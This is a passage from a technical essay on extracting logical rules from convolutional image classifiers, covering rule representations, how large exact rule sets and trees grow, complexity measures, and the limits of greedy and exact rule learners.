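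Checking the rule at all 676 positions gives a grid of true and false values, much like a feature map. The image contains the bar if at least one entry is true, which is a logical "or" over the grid. Burkhardt and colleagues use the same operation to represent pooling layers.

*The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same technique. A Tsetlin machine learns many conjunctions of literals directly from data, and these vote on the label. The convolutional version checks each conjunction on every patch of the image and counts it as true if it holds on any of them. It also has literals for position, because without them a rule could match a stroke anywhere in the image, and a loop at the top would look the same as a loop at the bottom. One pattern shown in the paper, for the upper right of a 0, applies only at horizontal positions 9 to 17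 and vertical positions 1 to 6. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) uses the same kind of coordinate literals.

Granmo and colleagues reached a peak accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST using patterns of 10×10 pixels and 8,000 conjunctions per class. Conditions on pixels can therefore classify digits accurately, though people may not want to read that many conjunctions.

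Neither kind of rule requires access to a network's weights, so a pedagogical method could use them too. But its learning problem would be harder than that of Burkhardt and colleagues' method, which is decompositional and records the output of each filter at every position. In the 28×28 example, one image would give their method 676 labelled patches. A pedagogical method gets one label for the whole image and has to determine which patch was responsible.

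Granmo and colleagues' algorithm handles this by randomly picking one of the patches where a conjunction holds and adjusting the conjunction to that patch. It needs only one label per image. If those labels came from a convolutional network instead of people, the result would be a pedagogical extractor whose rules can match a pattern anywhere in the image. Granmo and colleagues did not try this because they wanted an alternative to convolutional networks, but their algorithm suggests that researchers could have worked around the problem of position.

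### Using something other than pixels

The literals also need not be the network's raw inputs. A black-box method cannot use the weights or hidden units, but it can use anything it can calculate from the image. The available substitutes for raw inputs all have drawbacks.

Superpixels, the patches that LIME uses, each belong to a single picture and so cannot appear in a global rule. Squares on a fixed grid exist in every picture, but they may cut an object in half, and a rule still needs a way to describe what is in a square.

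A rule can compare an image patch with example patches. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) does this for gastrointestinal images and obtains 35 rules with at most six conditions each from one data set. A rule from another data set counts a patch as abnormal if its similarity to an abnormal example is high and its similarity to a normal example is low. A reader can look at both examples but can't tell from them which aspects of a patch make it count as similar. The method is also not black-box, because it measures similarity on the internal features of a vision transformer, a type of image network that is not convolutional.

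Lower resolution reduces the number of literals but discards detail that the network may use. Shrinking a 28×28 image to 7×7 replaces each block of 16 pixels with its average. If four of the 16 are white and the rest are black, they can be arranged in 1,820 ways, all with the same average. A rule about averages gives the same output for all of them even if the network does not, which limits the rule's fidelity. For photographs, "the top left block is dark" is also hardly more informative than the same statement about a pixel.

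Literals can also be named objects. For example, *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability* (2024) recognises pictures of protests from the objects in them. Such rules need a separate method to find the objects first.

### Drawing the rule

Another option is to keep the pixels and change how the rule is presented. Burkhardt and colleagues draw each alternative as a small image in which white cells must be white, black cells must be black, and grey cells don't matter. The rule for the vertical bar is then a picture of a vertical bar, which a person can recognize at a glance. The original argument therefore has a gap, because a conjunction of pixels can have a definite meaning even if no single pixel does.

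A drawing of one conjunction shows every literal, so it loses no information. A rule with many alternatives needs many drawings, and researchers tend to merge them. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) combines the ten most heavily weighted rules for each type of clothing into one picture. Burkhardt and colleagues add up the drawings of all k alternatives, counting white literals as positive and black ones as negative, and rescale the total.

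The summed picture no longer shows which literals belong together. If A, B, C and D are pixels that must be white, "A and B, or C and D" produces the same picture as "A and C, or B and D", although an image in which only A and B are white satisfies only the first rule. Opposite literals also cancel out. The rule "A is white and B is black, or A is black and B is white" depends entirely on those two pixels, yet its summed picture shows both as grey, the colour for pixels that don't matter. A summed picture may give a good impression of a class, but nobody could use it to work out the label of a new image.

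*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) keeps the "and" between conditions by highlighting areas of a digit image and stating that the image is a 1 if all of them are black. But it first flattens the image into a single line of pixels, which puts vertical neighbours in an MNIST digit 28 places apart.

### When longer rules are easier to read

Burkhardt and colleagues' pictures suggest that longer rules can be easier to understand than short ones when the data are images. They extracted rules for digits and clothing with k set to values from 1 to 300. At low values, the rules often highlighted only a single pixel. At high values, the summed pictures looked almost like prototypes, such as a typical 2 or ankle boot. Researchers usually assume that short rules are easier to understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, warns that a rule with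 many conditions might become difficult to interpret.

They explain this with a distinction from *Shorter Rules Are Better, Aren't They?* (2016). A discriminative rule gives just enough information to separate one class from the others, while a characteristic rule describes what members of the class have in common. One rule on Fürnkranz's slides classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a pungent odour, which covers 256 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Anyone can understand this short, discriminative rule because a smell is meaningful to people, whereas an equally short rule about pixels shows the reader only a dot. Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2024), in *When Characteristic Rule-based Models Should Be Preferred Over Discriminative Ones*, argue more generally that characteristic rules, which are longer, are a genuine alternative.

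The search algorithm that Burkhardt and colleagues used probably accounts for much of the effect. When the current rule wrongly rejects an image, the algorithm often deletes every literal that disagrees with the image from one of the rule's alternatives. A single alternative has to fit every handwritten 2, and very few pixels have the same colour in all of them. With 150 alternatives, each has to fit only some of the 2s and can keep many more literals.

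The evidence for characteristic rules is weaker than the pictures suggest. k counts alternatives, not the literals in each, so the experiment compares small and large rule sets more directly than short and long rules. The filter was also as large as the image, so it had only one possible position, and the rules were in effect ordinary propositional rules over centred digits. Smaller filters, which would have used the position variable, gave no interpretable pictures on MNIST.

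Burkhardt and colleagues also did not test the pictures on readers. In their 2020 preprint, they wrote that the pictures were easier for the human eye to identify than the network's own filters. In the published version, they dropped this claim and wrote that showing such an advantage was not the goal.

Some independent evidence counts against measuring a rule's comprehensibility by its length alone, which would rank a rule about one pixel above a rule whose pixels look like a 2. Fürnkranz's slides summarise a crowdsourcing study, connected with *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), in which people compared rules from four domains. Length made no difference to plausibility in two domains, and people found the longer rules more plausible in the other two. This doesn't show that people understand longer rules better, because they can find a rule plausible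 without being able to apply it.

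## How large the rule sets become

A drawing can make one conjunction of pixels easy to read, but it helps little if there are a million. An exact rule set for a network may exist but be too large for a person to read, and even a small one may be hard to read.

Some rule set always matches the network perfectly, but it may be too large to be useful. For 28×28 black-and-white images, one could write a conjunction of 784 literals, one per pixel, for every image that the network labels "3". The result would be a lookup table of up to 2^784 conjunctions, or about 10^236, and readers would learn nothing from it.

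### Networks as decision trees

Networks of ReLU units, which are very common, have a more compact exact equivalent. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, only multiplication and addition remain, so the network's output is a linear formula in the pixels.

For example, a network might receive two pixels with brightness a and b, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes a − b, the other computes a + b − 1, and the score is the sum of their outputs.

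| a > b | a + b > 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2a − 1 |
| yes | no | a − b |
| no | yes | a + b − 1 |
| no | no | 0 |

This table is a decision tree with four leaves, each holding a linear formula. Adding a second-layer unit that is on when the score exceeds 0.5 requires a different test on the pixels in each of the first three rows. The test is a > 0.75 in the top row and a − b > 0.5 in the next. The bottom row needs no test because its score is always 0, so the unit is never on. The tree therefore grows from four leaves to seven.

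*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) showed that this construction works for networks in general, including convolutional ones. The tree has one level of tests for each hidden unit. Each ReLU unit can at most double the number of linear pieces (*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, 2018), so a network with d hidden units has at most 2^d pieces.

Aytekin points out that 64 filters in the first layer would already give at least 2^64 branches, which he calls "already intractable". A convolutional layer can produce even more, because each filter makes a separate decision at every position. With 32 filters and 784 positions, the first layer alone has 25,088 units and could produce up to about 10^7552 leaves. Pooling adds more tests. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) use six comparisons to rank the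 values in each two-by-two block.

The tree is much larger than the network because it repeats what the network stores once. Jaakkola and Lee describe the same difference in size in *Locally Constant Networks*, where M neurons are enough to represent a tree of linear tests with 2^M leaves.

### How many of the leaves are real

Many combinations of on and off units cannot occur. Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² and obtained a tree with 16 leaves. Some tests were redundant, since any x below −1.16 is also below 0.32, and removing them left five leaves. The smaller tree is easy to read and shows that the network approximates the curve with five straight lines. The boundaries on the left do not mirror those on the right, so the network did not learn the symmetry of the problem.

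Larger networks also have far fewer pieces than the theoretical maximum. Deep networks can in principle have exponentially more pieces than shallow ones with the same number of parameters, according to work summarised in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). But *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) found that ordinary training does not produce that many. Hanin and Rolnick counted the patterns of on and off units along flat two-dimensional slices through the space of MNIST images. A network with n hidden units had about n²/2 patterns in a slice, and the number changed little during training. For 60 units that is about 1,800 patterns, compared with a maximum of 2^60, or about 10^18.

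But a slice has only two dimensions, and the space of MNIST images has 784. For the whole space, Hanin and Rolnick expect at most n^784/784! patterns on average when n is much larger than 784. With 10,000 units this is about 10^1205, which is far below the ceiling of 2^10,000 (about 10^3010) but still too many for any reader or computer to work through. This is an upper estimate, so the true count could be lower. Their theorem also assumes that no two connections share a weight. Convolutional filters do share weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover convolutional networks.

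Monke and colleagues avoid the problem by building only those branches that at least one example in the data follows, so the tree cannot have more leaves than there are examples. They tested the method on small networks for tabular data and extrapolated that 10,000 hidden units would require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier algorithm would have needed at least 2 × 10^23 gigabytes. Their code handles only fully connected networks so far, although their theory covers convolutional ones. If a new input produces a pattern that no earlier example produced, the tree has no branch for it.

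Pruning doesn't make the individual tests easier to read. In a fully connected network with 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the path to a single leaf can contain 10,000 tests with up to 784 weights each, for a total of up to 7.84 million weights. Monke and colleagues themselves describe the trees as "too complex to understand" and use them to calculate how much each input contributes to the output.

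### Finding a smaller equivalent

The tree built from the units may be larger than necessary. Different patterns of units sometimes give the same formula, and a tree that only has to reproduce labels can merge neighbouring pieces with the same label. In principle, one could search for the smallest tree that still matches the network exactly.

No efficient method can find the smallest exact tree for every network, unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear piece is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. If a tree has linear formulas in its leaves, it can shrink to a single leaf exactly when the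 network computes one linear formula everywhere. A method that always found the smallest exact tree would therefore also decide whether the network has more than one piece, so finding that tree is NP-hard too.

For a network with one hidden layer, deciding whether there is more than one piece is easy, but Stargalla and colleagues showed that counting the pieces exactly is hard. With two or more hidden layers, no fast algorithm can even estimate the number to within an exponential factor, under standard assumptions.

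These results concern the worst case. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They report that one important class of solvers has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. A particular network might therefore have a small equivalent that a good search could find.

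Some functions that a small network can compute have no small rule set over individual pixels. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of 16 black-and-white pixels are white. A single hidden layer of 16 ReLU units can compute this. Changing any pixel changes the output, so every conjunction must include all 16 pixels, and the shortest DNF has 32,768 conjunctions. A decision tree that tests one pixel at a time needs 65,536 leaves. If the tree can test how many pixels are white, 17 leaves are enough.

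This example shows that the size of a rule set can depend much more on which conditions its rules can use than on the size of the network. Nobody trains an image classifier to count pixels in this way, so we can't conclude from the example that the rules for real classifiers must be large.

### Measures of size

Researchers usually count the rules, the literals, the leaves of a tree, or its depth, meaning the largest number of tests on any path. These measures can disagree even on something as simple as the lender's two-of-three rule:

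| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| M-of-N rule | 1 rule, 3 literals |
| DNF | 3 conjunctions, 6 literals in total |
| Tree testing one input at a time | 5 tests, 6 leaves, depth 3 |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure the complexity of an M-of-N rule by the length of the equivalent DNF. The DNF has one conjunction of M literals for each of the C(N,M) ways to choose M literals out of N, so the complexity is M × C(N,M). For the lender's rule this is 2 × 3 = 6.

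The measure becomes large when M is about half of N. A 13-of-13 rule is one conjunction of 13 literals, and a 1-of-13 rule is 13 conjunctions of one literal, so both have complexity 13. A 7-of-13 rule expands to 1,716 conjunctions of seven literals, which gives a complexity of 12,012. This probably overstates how hard the rule is to read, because a reader can count the true literals without writing out every conjunction, but it does reflect how many different situations the rule covers.

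Their worked example comes from a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They chose the first-layer unit whose state gave the most information about the network's label. Its input is a 5×5 patch, so the literals in its rules are conditions on 25 pixels. The search produced three different rules for when the unit is on, depending on how heavily it penalised complexity.

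| Rule | Complexity | Error as printed | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.043% | 4.3% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0.13% | 13% |

The printed errors are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. For the last layer of an MNIST network, the same paper's text gives an error of 0.013%, but a table gives 98.7% accuracy for similar rules, an error of 1.3%.

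On this reading, going from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 makes the rule more than 500 times less complex and adds less than two points of error. Going on to a single pixel triples the error. The search chooses among such rules by minimising

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R),

where E(R) is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, and β sets the price of complexity. C(R) is the logarithm of the rule's complexity divided by the logarithm of the highest complexity possible with that number of inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1. With 25 inputs, the three rules score about 0.49, 0.14 and 0. The 5-of-13 rule then has the lowest loss when β is below about 0.05, the single pixel wins when β is above about 0.63, and the 3-of-4 rule wins in between.

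### Rules for each layer of a convolutional network

Odense and d'Avila Garcez used this loss to measure how well rules can describe each layer of a network. Their decompositional method turns each input of a unit into a yes-or-no literal by choosing a threshold, then sorts the literals by the size of their weights. It considers only rules that use the first N literals on the sorted list. For a unit with 25 inputs, this leaves 325 rules to test, excluding the two that always give the same answer. Allowing any subset of the literals would give more than 400 million.

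A shortcut like this could miss good rules, so the researchers compared it on small networks with CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists within set limits. At similar complexity, the CORELS rules were about half a percentage point to three points more accurate. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units, so the researchers could not make the same comparison on the convolutional networks.

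They then trained three networks on MNIST, each with two convolutional layers of 16 and 8 filters, a dense layer of 128 units, and a softmax layer that outputs a probability for each digit. One network used ReLU units in its convolutional layers, and another used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. They trained the third network's first three layers as an autoencoder, to reconstruct images without labels, before training the softmax layer to classify. They tested the rules on 5,000 images, using the network's own values as the inputs to each layer's rules so that errors did not carry over from one layer to the next.

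Rules for the inner layers were mostly either large or inaccurate. In each layer, the lowest error that rules could reach was about the same for the ReLU and tanh networks, but the tanh network's rules could be made much simpler before the error rose. The dense third layer had the worst results in both networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because a unit there has many inputs that matter little individually but have a considerable effect together.

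In the autoencoder's second layer, rules with a complexity of 0.144 had an error of 6.1%, compared with 6.6% at 0.18 for the tanh network. With the simplest rules, at a complexity of around 0.05, the autoencoder had the higher error, 9.6% compared with 8.4% for tanh. The autoencoder's third layer was easier to describe than the third layer of either other network.

Rules for the softmax layer, by contrast, were both simple and accurate in the ReLU and tanh networks, and some used only 3 of the 128 units. For the softmax layer on top of the autoencoder, the search found no accurate rules at any complexity, although the paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the successes.

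Rule extraction at the last layer succeeded on two more convolutional networks, one for Fashion-MNIST and one for the Olivetti faces. Fidelity here means agreement with a single output unit.

| Data set | Inputs to softmax layer | Complexity, β = 0 | Fidelity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
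| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

The complexity scores make the Fashion-MNIST rules look simpler than they are. The scale is logarithmic and its maximum depends on the number of inputs, so a score of 0.06 represents different rule sizes in the two rows. With 128 inputs, it corresponds to a DNF of roughly 200 literals, about the size of a 3-of-9 rule, which is easy to read. With 1,024 inputs, it corresponds to a DNF of the order of 10^18 literals, about the size of a 30-of-60 rule, which would be hard to read.

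Fidelity is also high partly because each class is rare. About one MNIST image in ten shows a given digit, so a rule that always answered "not a 7" would agree with the "7" unit about 90% of the time. The 98.7% fidelity is still good, since it is far above 90%, but if ten rules are each wrong on 1.3% of images, at least one of them could be wrong on as many as 13% of images.

### From hidden units to pixels

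Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. This is a serious problem for decompositional methods, which need acceptable rules at every layer to get from pixels to labels. It matters much less for pedagogical methods, which never describe the hidden units. A network can compute something simple in a complicated way. For example, two hidden units may each need a long rule but cancel each other out, so neither affects the label and a pedagogical method needs no rules for them.

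The success at the softmax layer does not help a pedagogical method either, because the literals in those rules are hidden units, which a black-box method cannot use. Replacing them with pixels makes the rules grow very quickly. A 3-of-9 rule stands for 84 conjunctions of three units. If each unit needed a 5-of-13 rule over pixels, which stands for 1,287 conjunctions, each of the 84 would expand into about 2.1 billion, for a total of about 180 billion. Many of these might be redundant, and a direct search from pixels to labels might find much shorter rules, so the calculation shows only that simple rules at every layer would not guarantee simple rules overall.

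The study also tested only one form of rule, with one threshold per input and literals in order of weight. A pedagogical extractor could use a different form, such as a pattern that may appear at any position. In the vertical bar example, this form reduced 676 alternatives to one. The results for the inner layers are therefore indirect evidence that pixel rules would be large. Direct evidence would require fitting rules to a convolutional network's labels and recording how fidelity changes as the size limit rises.

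### What readers can manage

Experiments with people support the common assumption that larger models are harder to understand, at least for small models of tabular data. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to answer questions about models in several formats. People made more mistakes, took longer and were less confident with larger models. Among the formats, decision tables did best on all three measures.

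In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. Larger rule sets slowed people down, but intermediate terms that the rules defined and then reused slowed them down more. Accuracy changed much less than speed. This counts against explaining a network through a hierarchy of rules, because every hidden unit in the hierarchy is an intermediate term that the reader has to remember, and these terms usually have no meaningful name.

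Neither experiment used images, and the models were tiny compared with the rule sets an image classifier might need, so the experiments don't establish the size at which rules over pixels become unreadable. No experiment is needed to see that the longest rules are unreadable, though. Written out in full, the 5-of-13 rule has 6,435 literals, which would take about an hour and three quarters to read at one literal per second, and it describes only one unit at one position in the first layer. The same rule takes a few seconds to read in M-of-N form, so at this scale notation matters at least as much as the complexity of what the rule describes.

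### Rules that only a computer reads

One reply is that people don't have to read the rules, because a computer can search a huge rule set for an input that violates some requirement, or prove that there is none. Vidal and Ferry list several uses for this technique, called formal verification, such as proving that small disturbances of an input cannot change the label. A program could also use Shi and colleagues' logical circuit to prove results such as their three-pixel rule for a handwritten 0, even though nobody would read the whole circuit.

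Such a proof applies to the network only if the rules match it exactly. Shi and colleagues' circuit does, because they built it from the network's weights. A pedagogical surrogate normally matches its network on most inputs, but a proof about the surrogate may not hold for the network on the rest, which are often the inputs that verification is meant to check.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer of their MNIST network with their most complex rules, which agree with its output units about 99.6% of the time on ordinary images. They then tried 1,000 images altered to fool the network. The network got all of them wrong, while the rules got 376 right. Anyone using the rules to verify the network would have wrongly concluded that it classified those 376 images correctly.

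The pruned trees of Monke and colleagues match the network exactly on the data used to build them but may have no branch for other inputs. This is a problem for a verifier, which needs to cover inputs that nobody has collected. Keeping every branch that some input could reach would solve this but would take a lot of time and memory.

Someone who has the weights can also verify the network without extracting rules. A verifier can represent each ReLU unit by one yes-or-no variable and use a solver to search the combinations, so 10,000 units need 10,000 variables instead of a tree with up to 2^10,000 leaves. The search may still take very long, but writing out the tree first would not make it easier.

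Large pedagogical rule sets are most useful for verification when they replace the network. Proofs about the rules then apply to the system in use, and imperfect fidelity to the network no longer matters as long as the rules are accurate enough. Granmo and colleagues' digit classifier, with 8,000 conjunctions per class, suggests that a rule set of this size can reach good accuracy on simple images. But the rules would then be a substitute for the convolutional network rather than an explanation of it.

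## Rule learners faced with thousands of inputs

Pedagogical extraction trains an ordinary symbolic learner on the network's labels, so any difficulty that learner has with images limits the extraction too. Even if a short, faithful rule set exists, the learner may not find it. Some learners run quickly on thousands of inputs but miss certain patterns. Others would find the best possible rules if they could finish the search, but they cannot finish it with so many inputs.

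### Greedy trees

C4.5 and CART, two of the best-known tree learners, are greedy, meaning that they choose each test for its immediate benefit and never reconsider it. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) sets out the steps they share:

1. For every input and every threshold, split the examples into those above and below the threshold, and measure how much purer the labels become.
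2. Make the best of these splits the root of the tree.
3. Repeat the procedure separately on each of the two groups.
4. Stop at a chosen depth and give each leaf the majority label of its examples.

C4.5 is practical even for images. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, says that it takes on the order of nk² steps for n examples and k features. One factor of k comes from the possibility that a tree has as many levels as there are features. With a limit of ten levels, the number of steps is closer to 10nk, or about 470 million for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The same number of 224×224 colour images would take about 90 billion steps, which is slow but feasible.

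The supply of examples is a more serious limit. Ten even splits divide 60,000 images into groups of about 59, and sixteen would leave less than one image per leaf on average. In small groups, it is hard to tell a pixel that predicts the label from one that matches it by chance. If a node has 100 images and their labels are unrelated to any of 784 independent pixels, the best pixel will still typically show a gain of about 0.07 bits. With 150,528 inputs the figure is about 0.15 bits, so nearly 200 times as many inputs only roughly double this chance gain. With 10,000 images at the node, both figures are a hundred times smaller. A pedagogical method can obtain the extra images by querying the network, as TREPAN does.

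### Why a greedy learner misses parity

More examples do not help much when no single pixel carries information about the label. This is the case with the two-input parity function, also called XOR, where the label is "yes" when exactly one of two pixels is white.

| Pixel A | Pixel B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| black | black | no |
| black | white | yes |
| white | black | yes |
| white | white | no |

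If the four cases are equally common, half of all images are a "yes". So are half of the images where A is white and half of those where A is black. Testing A therefore gains nothing, and neither does testing B or any irrelevant pixel. A tree with four leaves computes the function exactly, as *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) points out, but a greedy learner has no basis for choosing the first split. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) works through a version with two continuous inputs, where CART picks its first split at random. Forcing that split to the right place gives a perfect tree of depth two.

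With only two inputs, a random choice often does little harm. With 784, a random choice at the root has about a 1 in 390 chance of testing A or B. If the learner picks an irrelevant pixel, it has to choose again on each side of the split, with half as many images. After sixteen splits, no images are left to divide, and a given branch has had only about a 4% chance of testing either relevant pixel.

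*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error of greedy trees in an idealised version of this problem with d inputs and n examples. If n is at most 2^(δ(d−1)/2 − 2), the expected squared error of any greedy tree is at least 1 − δ times the variance of the function, which is the error from always predicting the average. For 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the tree's error is at least 95% of that variance. A greedy tree would need more than 10^58 examples to have any chance of reducing its error to half the variance.

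Parity matters for images because "these two neighbouring pixels differ" is both a parity function and a crude edge detector. If a collection contains dark objects on light backgrounds as often as the reverse, a single pixel may reveal very little about an object's outline. MNIST does not have this problem because its digits are always light on dark.

A method that can query the network can instead take one image, change each pixel in turn, and record which changes alter the label. For two-input parity, this identifies A and B with certainty in 785 queries. C4.5 does not construct such queries, so an extractor that only relabels the training images and runs C4.5 on them does not benefit from access to the network.

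### C4.5 compared with DeepRED

Zilke's master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, introduced DeepRED and compared it with this kind of simple extractor. The baseline was C4.5, trained on the network's labels for the training examples, with no extra queries and a maximum depth of ten.

One test used parity over eight binary inputs. Zilke built a seven-layer network by hand to compute it, because training one is difficult, and gave the extractors up to 150 of the 256 possible input combinations. Another test used a network that told zeros from other digits in MNIST images. This network had only dense layers, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, and 2 outputs, and it was 98.8% accurate on test images.

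| Network | Extractor | Fidelity | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-input parity | C4.5 | never above 50% | not reported |
| Eight-input parity | DeepRED | 100% | 1,024 |
| MNIST, zero or not | C4.5 | about 94% | 8 |
| MNIST, zero or not | C4.5 | about 96% | 271 |
| MNIST, zero or not | DeepRED | 87% | 1 |
| MNIST, zero or not | DeepRED | 94% | 120,426 |

The parity result is less damaging to black-box methods than it appears. Changing any one input reverses the label, so the 150 known cases help little in predicting the other 106. But the network could have labelled those 106 too, and Zilke notes that C4.5 could find the full rule set from all 256 cases.

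DeepRED itself applies C4.5 one layer at a time. Whether this greedy learner succeeds depends on the conditions available to it, and it succeeds on parity because the hand-built network breaks the problem into steps it can handle. In the first hidden layer, one unit detects that two inputs are both on and another that they are both off. Testing either input gives 0.31 bits of information about each unit, whereas it gives none about parity.

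On MNIST, the black-box baseline, C4.5, did much better than the decompositional method, DeepRED. Only 4 of DeepRED's 21 runs finished within 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory. One of the others had extracted 275,104 rules but ran out of time while calculating their fidelity. C4.5 found its eight-literal rule set from a tenth of the training data, or about 1,200 images, which is fewer than two per pixel.

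This task was easy, though. Always answering "not a zero" would be right on 55% of the test images, and DeepRED's single condition on one pixel raised the agreement to 87%. Centred zeros have a hole in the middle, so one well-placed pixel is very informative. The result shows that a greedy tree can work with 784 inputs when individual pixels are informative. In photographs they seldom are, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work there.

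### Searching instead of guessing

A learner could avoid the greedy mistake by considering combinations of pixels from the start. This is easy for two-input parity, because 784 pixels form only 306,936 pairs, but parity over eight unknown pixels would require considering about 3.4 × 10^18 sets.

M-of-N rules have the same problem. With 64 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 1.2 billion possible M-of-N rules with five literals, and with 784 inputs there are about 390 trillion. Al Iqbal notes that methods that search for subsets of a unit's weights, as the early M-of-N extractors do, take exponential time, and that the earliest black-box searches over combinations of input values can also take exponential time. TREPAN adds literals one at a time, which leaves about 3,000 candidates per step, but its greedy start makes it miss parity too.

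Inductive logic programming learns rules with variables, such as the earlier rule for a vertical bar that can appear anywhere. It suits images in principle, since nine literals replace 6,084. But the learner has to discover how the variables relate to one another as well as what colour each pixel is. With nine pixel variables, the relations "is directly right of" and "is directly below", and the properties "white" and "black", there are 162 possible literals. Describing the bar takes 17, eight to link the pixels and nine to colour them, and there are about 4 × 10^22 ways to choose 17 from 162.

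Fixing the 3×3 window in advance removes most of this work. Each of the nine cells must then be white, black or either, which leaves 19,683 patterns. Checking one pattern at all 676 positions in 60,000 images takes about 40 million patch comparisons, which is manageable. But the person who fixes the window builds into the learner the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter and a limit on how far apart they can be. A convolutional network's designer supplies similar information by choosing the filter size.

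### Exact learners

Exact learners guarantee the best model of a given size. They describe the whole learning problem to a general-purpose solver, or search it with dynamic programming, which stores the solutions to smaller problems and reuses them. Vidal and Ferry write the search for a surrogate g of a network h as

minimise L(g, h) + λ × R(g),

where L measures disagreement with the network, R measures the surrogate's size, and λ sets the price of size. They point out that existing exact learners for trees and rule lists could solve this directly, with the network's outputs in place of the true labels.

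One formulation, by Aghaei and colleagues, treats the decision tree as a system of pipes. Each example is a unit of flow that enters at the root. For each node and feature, a yes-or-no variable records whether the node tests that feature, and these tests determine which way the example flows. Flow can leave through a leaf only if the leaf has the right label, so maximising the total flow maximises the number of correct answers. A tree of depth four on black-and-white MNIST images would need 11,760 variables for the tests and about 2.8 million for the flow of 60,000 images.

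The number of possible trees rises much faster than the number of variables.

| Depth | Tests | Ways to choose them, 64 inputs | Ways to choose them, 784 inputs | Distinct branches, 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 × 10^5 | 4.8 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 6.4 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^43 | 2.5 × 10^11 |

The last column shows why dynamic programming helps. Many trees share branches, so a program that solves each branch once has far fewer cases to consider. Solvers also rule out large groups of trees without examining them. But grey pixels make the search larger. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) notes that many exact methods must first turn continuous inputs into yes-or-no ones, which multiplies their number. With a separate condition for each of 255 brightness thresholds,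 784 pixels become 199,920 inputs.

Current methods are limited to very shallow trees. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), Quant-BnB, an exact method for continuous inputs, handles much larger data sets than general-purpose solvers but struggles beyond depth three. A tree of that depth has at most eight leaves, too few to have one for each of the ten digits.

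Methods that train deeper trees give up part of the guarantee of optimality. The moving-horizon method trains deep trees but is exact only at depth two. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) describes a method that searches exactly within a small set of promising features, chosen by a heuristic that may leave out features an optimal tree needs. It ran faster than the full search at depths two to four, but the computation still grows combinatorially with depth. Vidal and Ferry also describe SPLIT, which optimises the top levels of the tree exactly and builds the rest greedily. SPLIT would be enough for two-input parity, where the only difficulty is choosing the first test.

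CORELS, an exact learner for rule lists, can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of features, because each added feature multiplies the number of candidate rules. Exact learners can also guarantee agreement with a model on every input, but only with a mathematical description of the model, which a black-box method does not have.

On ordinary data, optimal trees are only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Vidal and Ferry report studies in which the difference on new examples was a few percentage points. For rule extraction, an exact learner could be more useful for diagnosis. If the best possible tree of a given size fits the network's labels poorly, a better search won't help, and the cause must be the size limit or the conditions the tree can use.

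### Stochastic local search

Local search gives up the guarantee altogether. It starts with a random rule set and corrects its mistakes one at a time. *Stochastic Local Search in k-term DNF Learning* (Rückert and Kramer, 2003) presents a version for lists of k conjunctions and compares it with general-purpose local search on deliberately hard problems. Burkhardt and colleagues adapted this version for rule extraction, usually with 40 conjunctions.

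The score of a rule set is the number of examples it misclassifies. At each step, the algorithm picks one of those examples at random.

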